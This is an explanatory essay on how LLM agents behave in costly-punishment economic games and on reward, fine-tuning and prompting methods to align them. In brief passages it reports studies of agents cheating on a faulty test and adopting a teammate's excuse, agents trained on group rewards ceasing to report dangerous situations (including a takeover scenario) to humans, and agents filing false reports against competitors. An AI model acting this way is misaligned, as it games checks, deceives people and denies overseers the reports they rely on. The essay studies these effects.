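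The reward therefore also has to value punishing unfairness, which is where severity and multiple objectives come in. Let $d$ be the number of points the divider keeps beyond half, and let $w$ be what the designer is willing to pay for each of them. The agent punishes whenever

$$c < wd$$

If $w = 1.25$, it will pay 1 point to punish a 16:14 split and up to 6 to punish a 20:10 split. Over the sixty combinations of split and price, it punishes 21 times, or 35%, which is exactly the human average. But it always punishes a 16:14 split when punishment is free, while 39% of people do, and never does when the price is 9, while 9% of people do. So it doesn't behave like a group of people, even though it matches their average and responds sensibly to price and severity. Somebody also has to choose $w$, and human behaviour is only one possible basis for the choice.

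Studies of interactive experience in related settings have had mixed results. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro agents cheated 78% of the time when a scripted teammate was silent, 98% when it said it had cheated, and 45% when it said it had reported the faulty test honestly. Some agents also adopted the teammate's excuse and called cheating the team's norm. The agents were reacting to a message, not being trained, but the result shows that what a model picks up from others depends on how those others behave.

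*Avalon-M1* (2026) followed agents through training on rewards that they earned as a group. The agents continued to recognise dangerous situations and refused to take part in them. But in two of three test scenarios, one about taking control from humans and one about a cyberattack, their reports to humans fell to nearly zero and stayed there. In the third, reporting fell and then recovered. One hypothesis in the paper is that reporting fell because training never rewarded the agents for contacting anyone outside the group. Social experience might therefore teach a model not to report danger to humans, as well as to weigh costs.

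Fine-tuning gives more direct control. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers computed the best choices for two invented players in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and trained GPT-4o on those choices. One player cares only about its own earnings. The other also considers what it would earn if its opponent acted as it does. This deliberately simple pipeline demonstrated that economists' utility functions can supply training data, but it did not involve costly punishment.

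Applying the method to an observer would teach the model any strange behavior that the chosen function produces. For example, training DeepSeek-V3 on the choices of the inequity-averse observer described earlier should make it much more sensitive to cost, but it would also teach the model to punish people who had shared equally whenever punishing was free.

Training a model on human choices would avoid the need to pick a formula. Liu and colleagues have 61,020 decisions that could serve as a training set, but they did not use them this way. A model trained on those decisions would learn the envy and inconsistency in them, along with the habits of a young Chinese-speaking sample playing for tiny sums. These traits would be welcome in a simulated participant but not in an agent that acts for someone else.

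Any such training might also change behaviour outside the game. Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents learned from medical and coding examples and later filed false reports against competitors. Training on reasonable choices in a punishment game is much less likely to cause harm, but a model that learned to keep its points there might also become less willing to help elsewhere when helping means giving something up. Researchers would need to test for this separately.

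Persona prompts are the remedy with the most direct evidence, since Liu and colleagues tested them on all four models. The prompts made the agents' patterns of emotion and choice more human, but changed their punishment rates by at most 7 percentage points. Personas may therefore improve simulations more than they would restrain agents, though researchers studying personality would have to account for how personas exaggerate the effects of traits.

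Dvorak and colleagues tried a lighter version, in which ChatGPT's decisions reflected a player's answers to seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Participants rated the personalised decisions as a better match for the other player (1.9 instead of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4), but they did not treat the model any better. Wang and colleagues' prompts had a much larger effect, perhaps because they specified how the agent should weigh its own interest against the common one instead of describing a person. A similar instruction might work for an observer, such as that the principal would give up at most 2 points to punish a mildly unfair split.

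The easiest change is to stop asking agents for emotion ratings, which Liu and colleagues tested for another purpose. This would only partly fix the problem, because three of the four models would still punish far more often than people. It also would not help researchers who need the ratings to simulate how people's emotions affect their choices.
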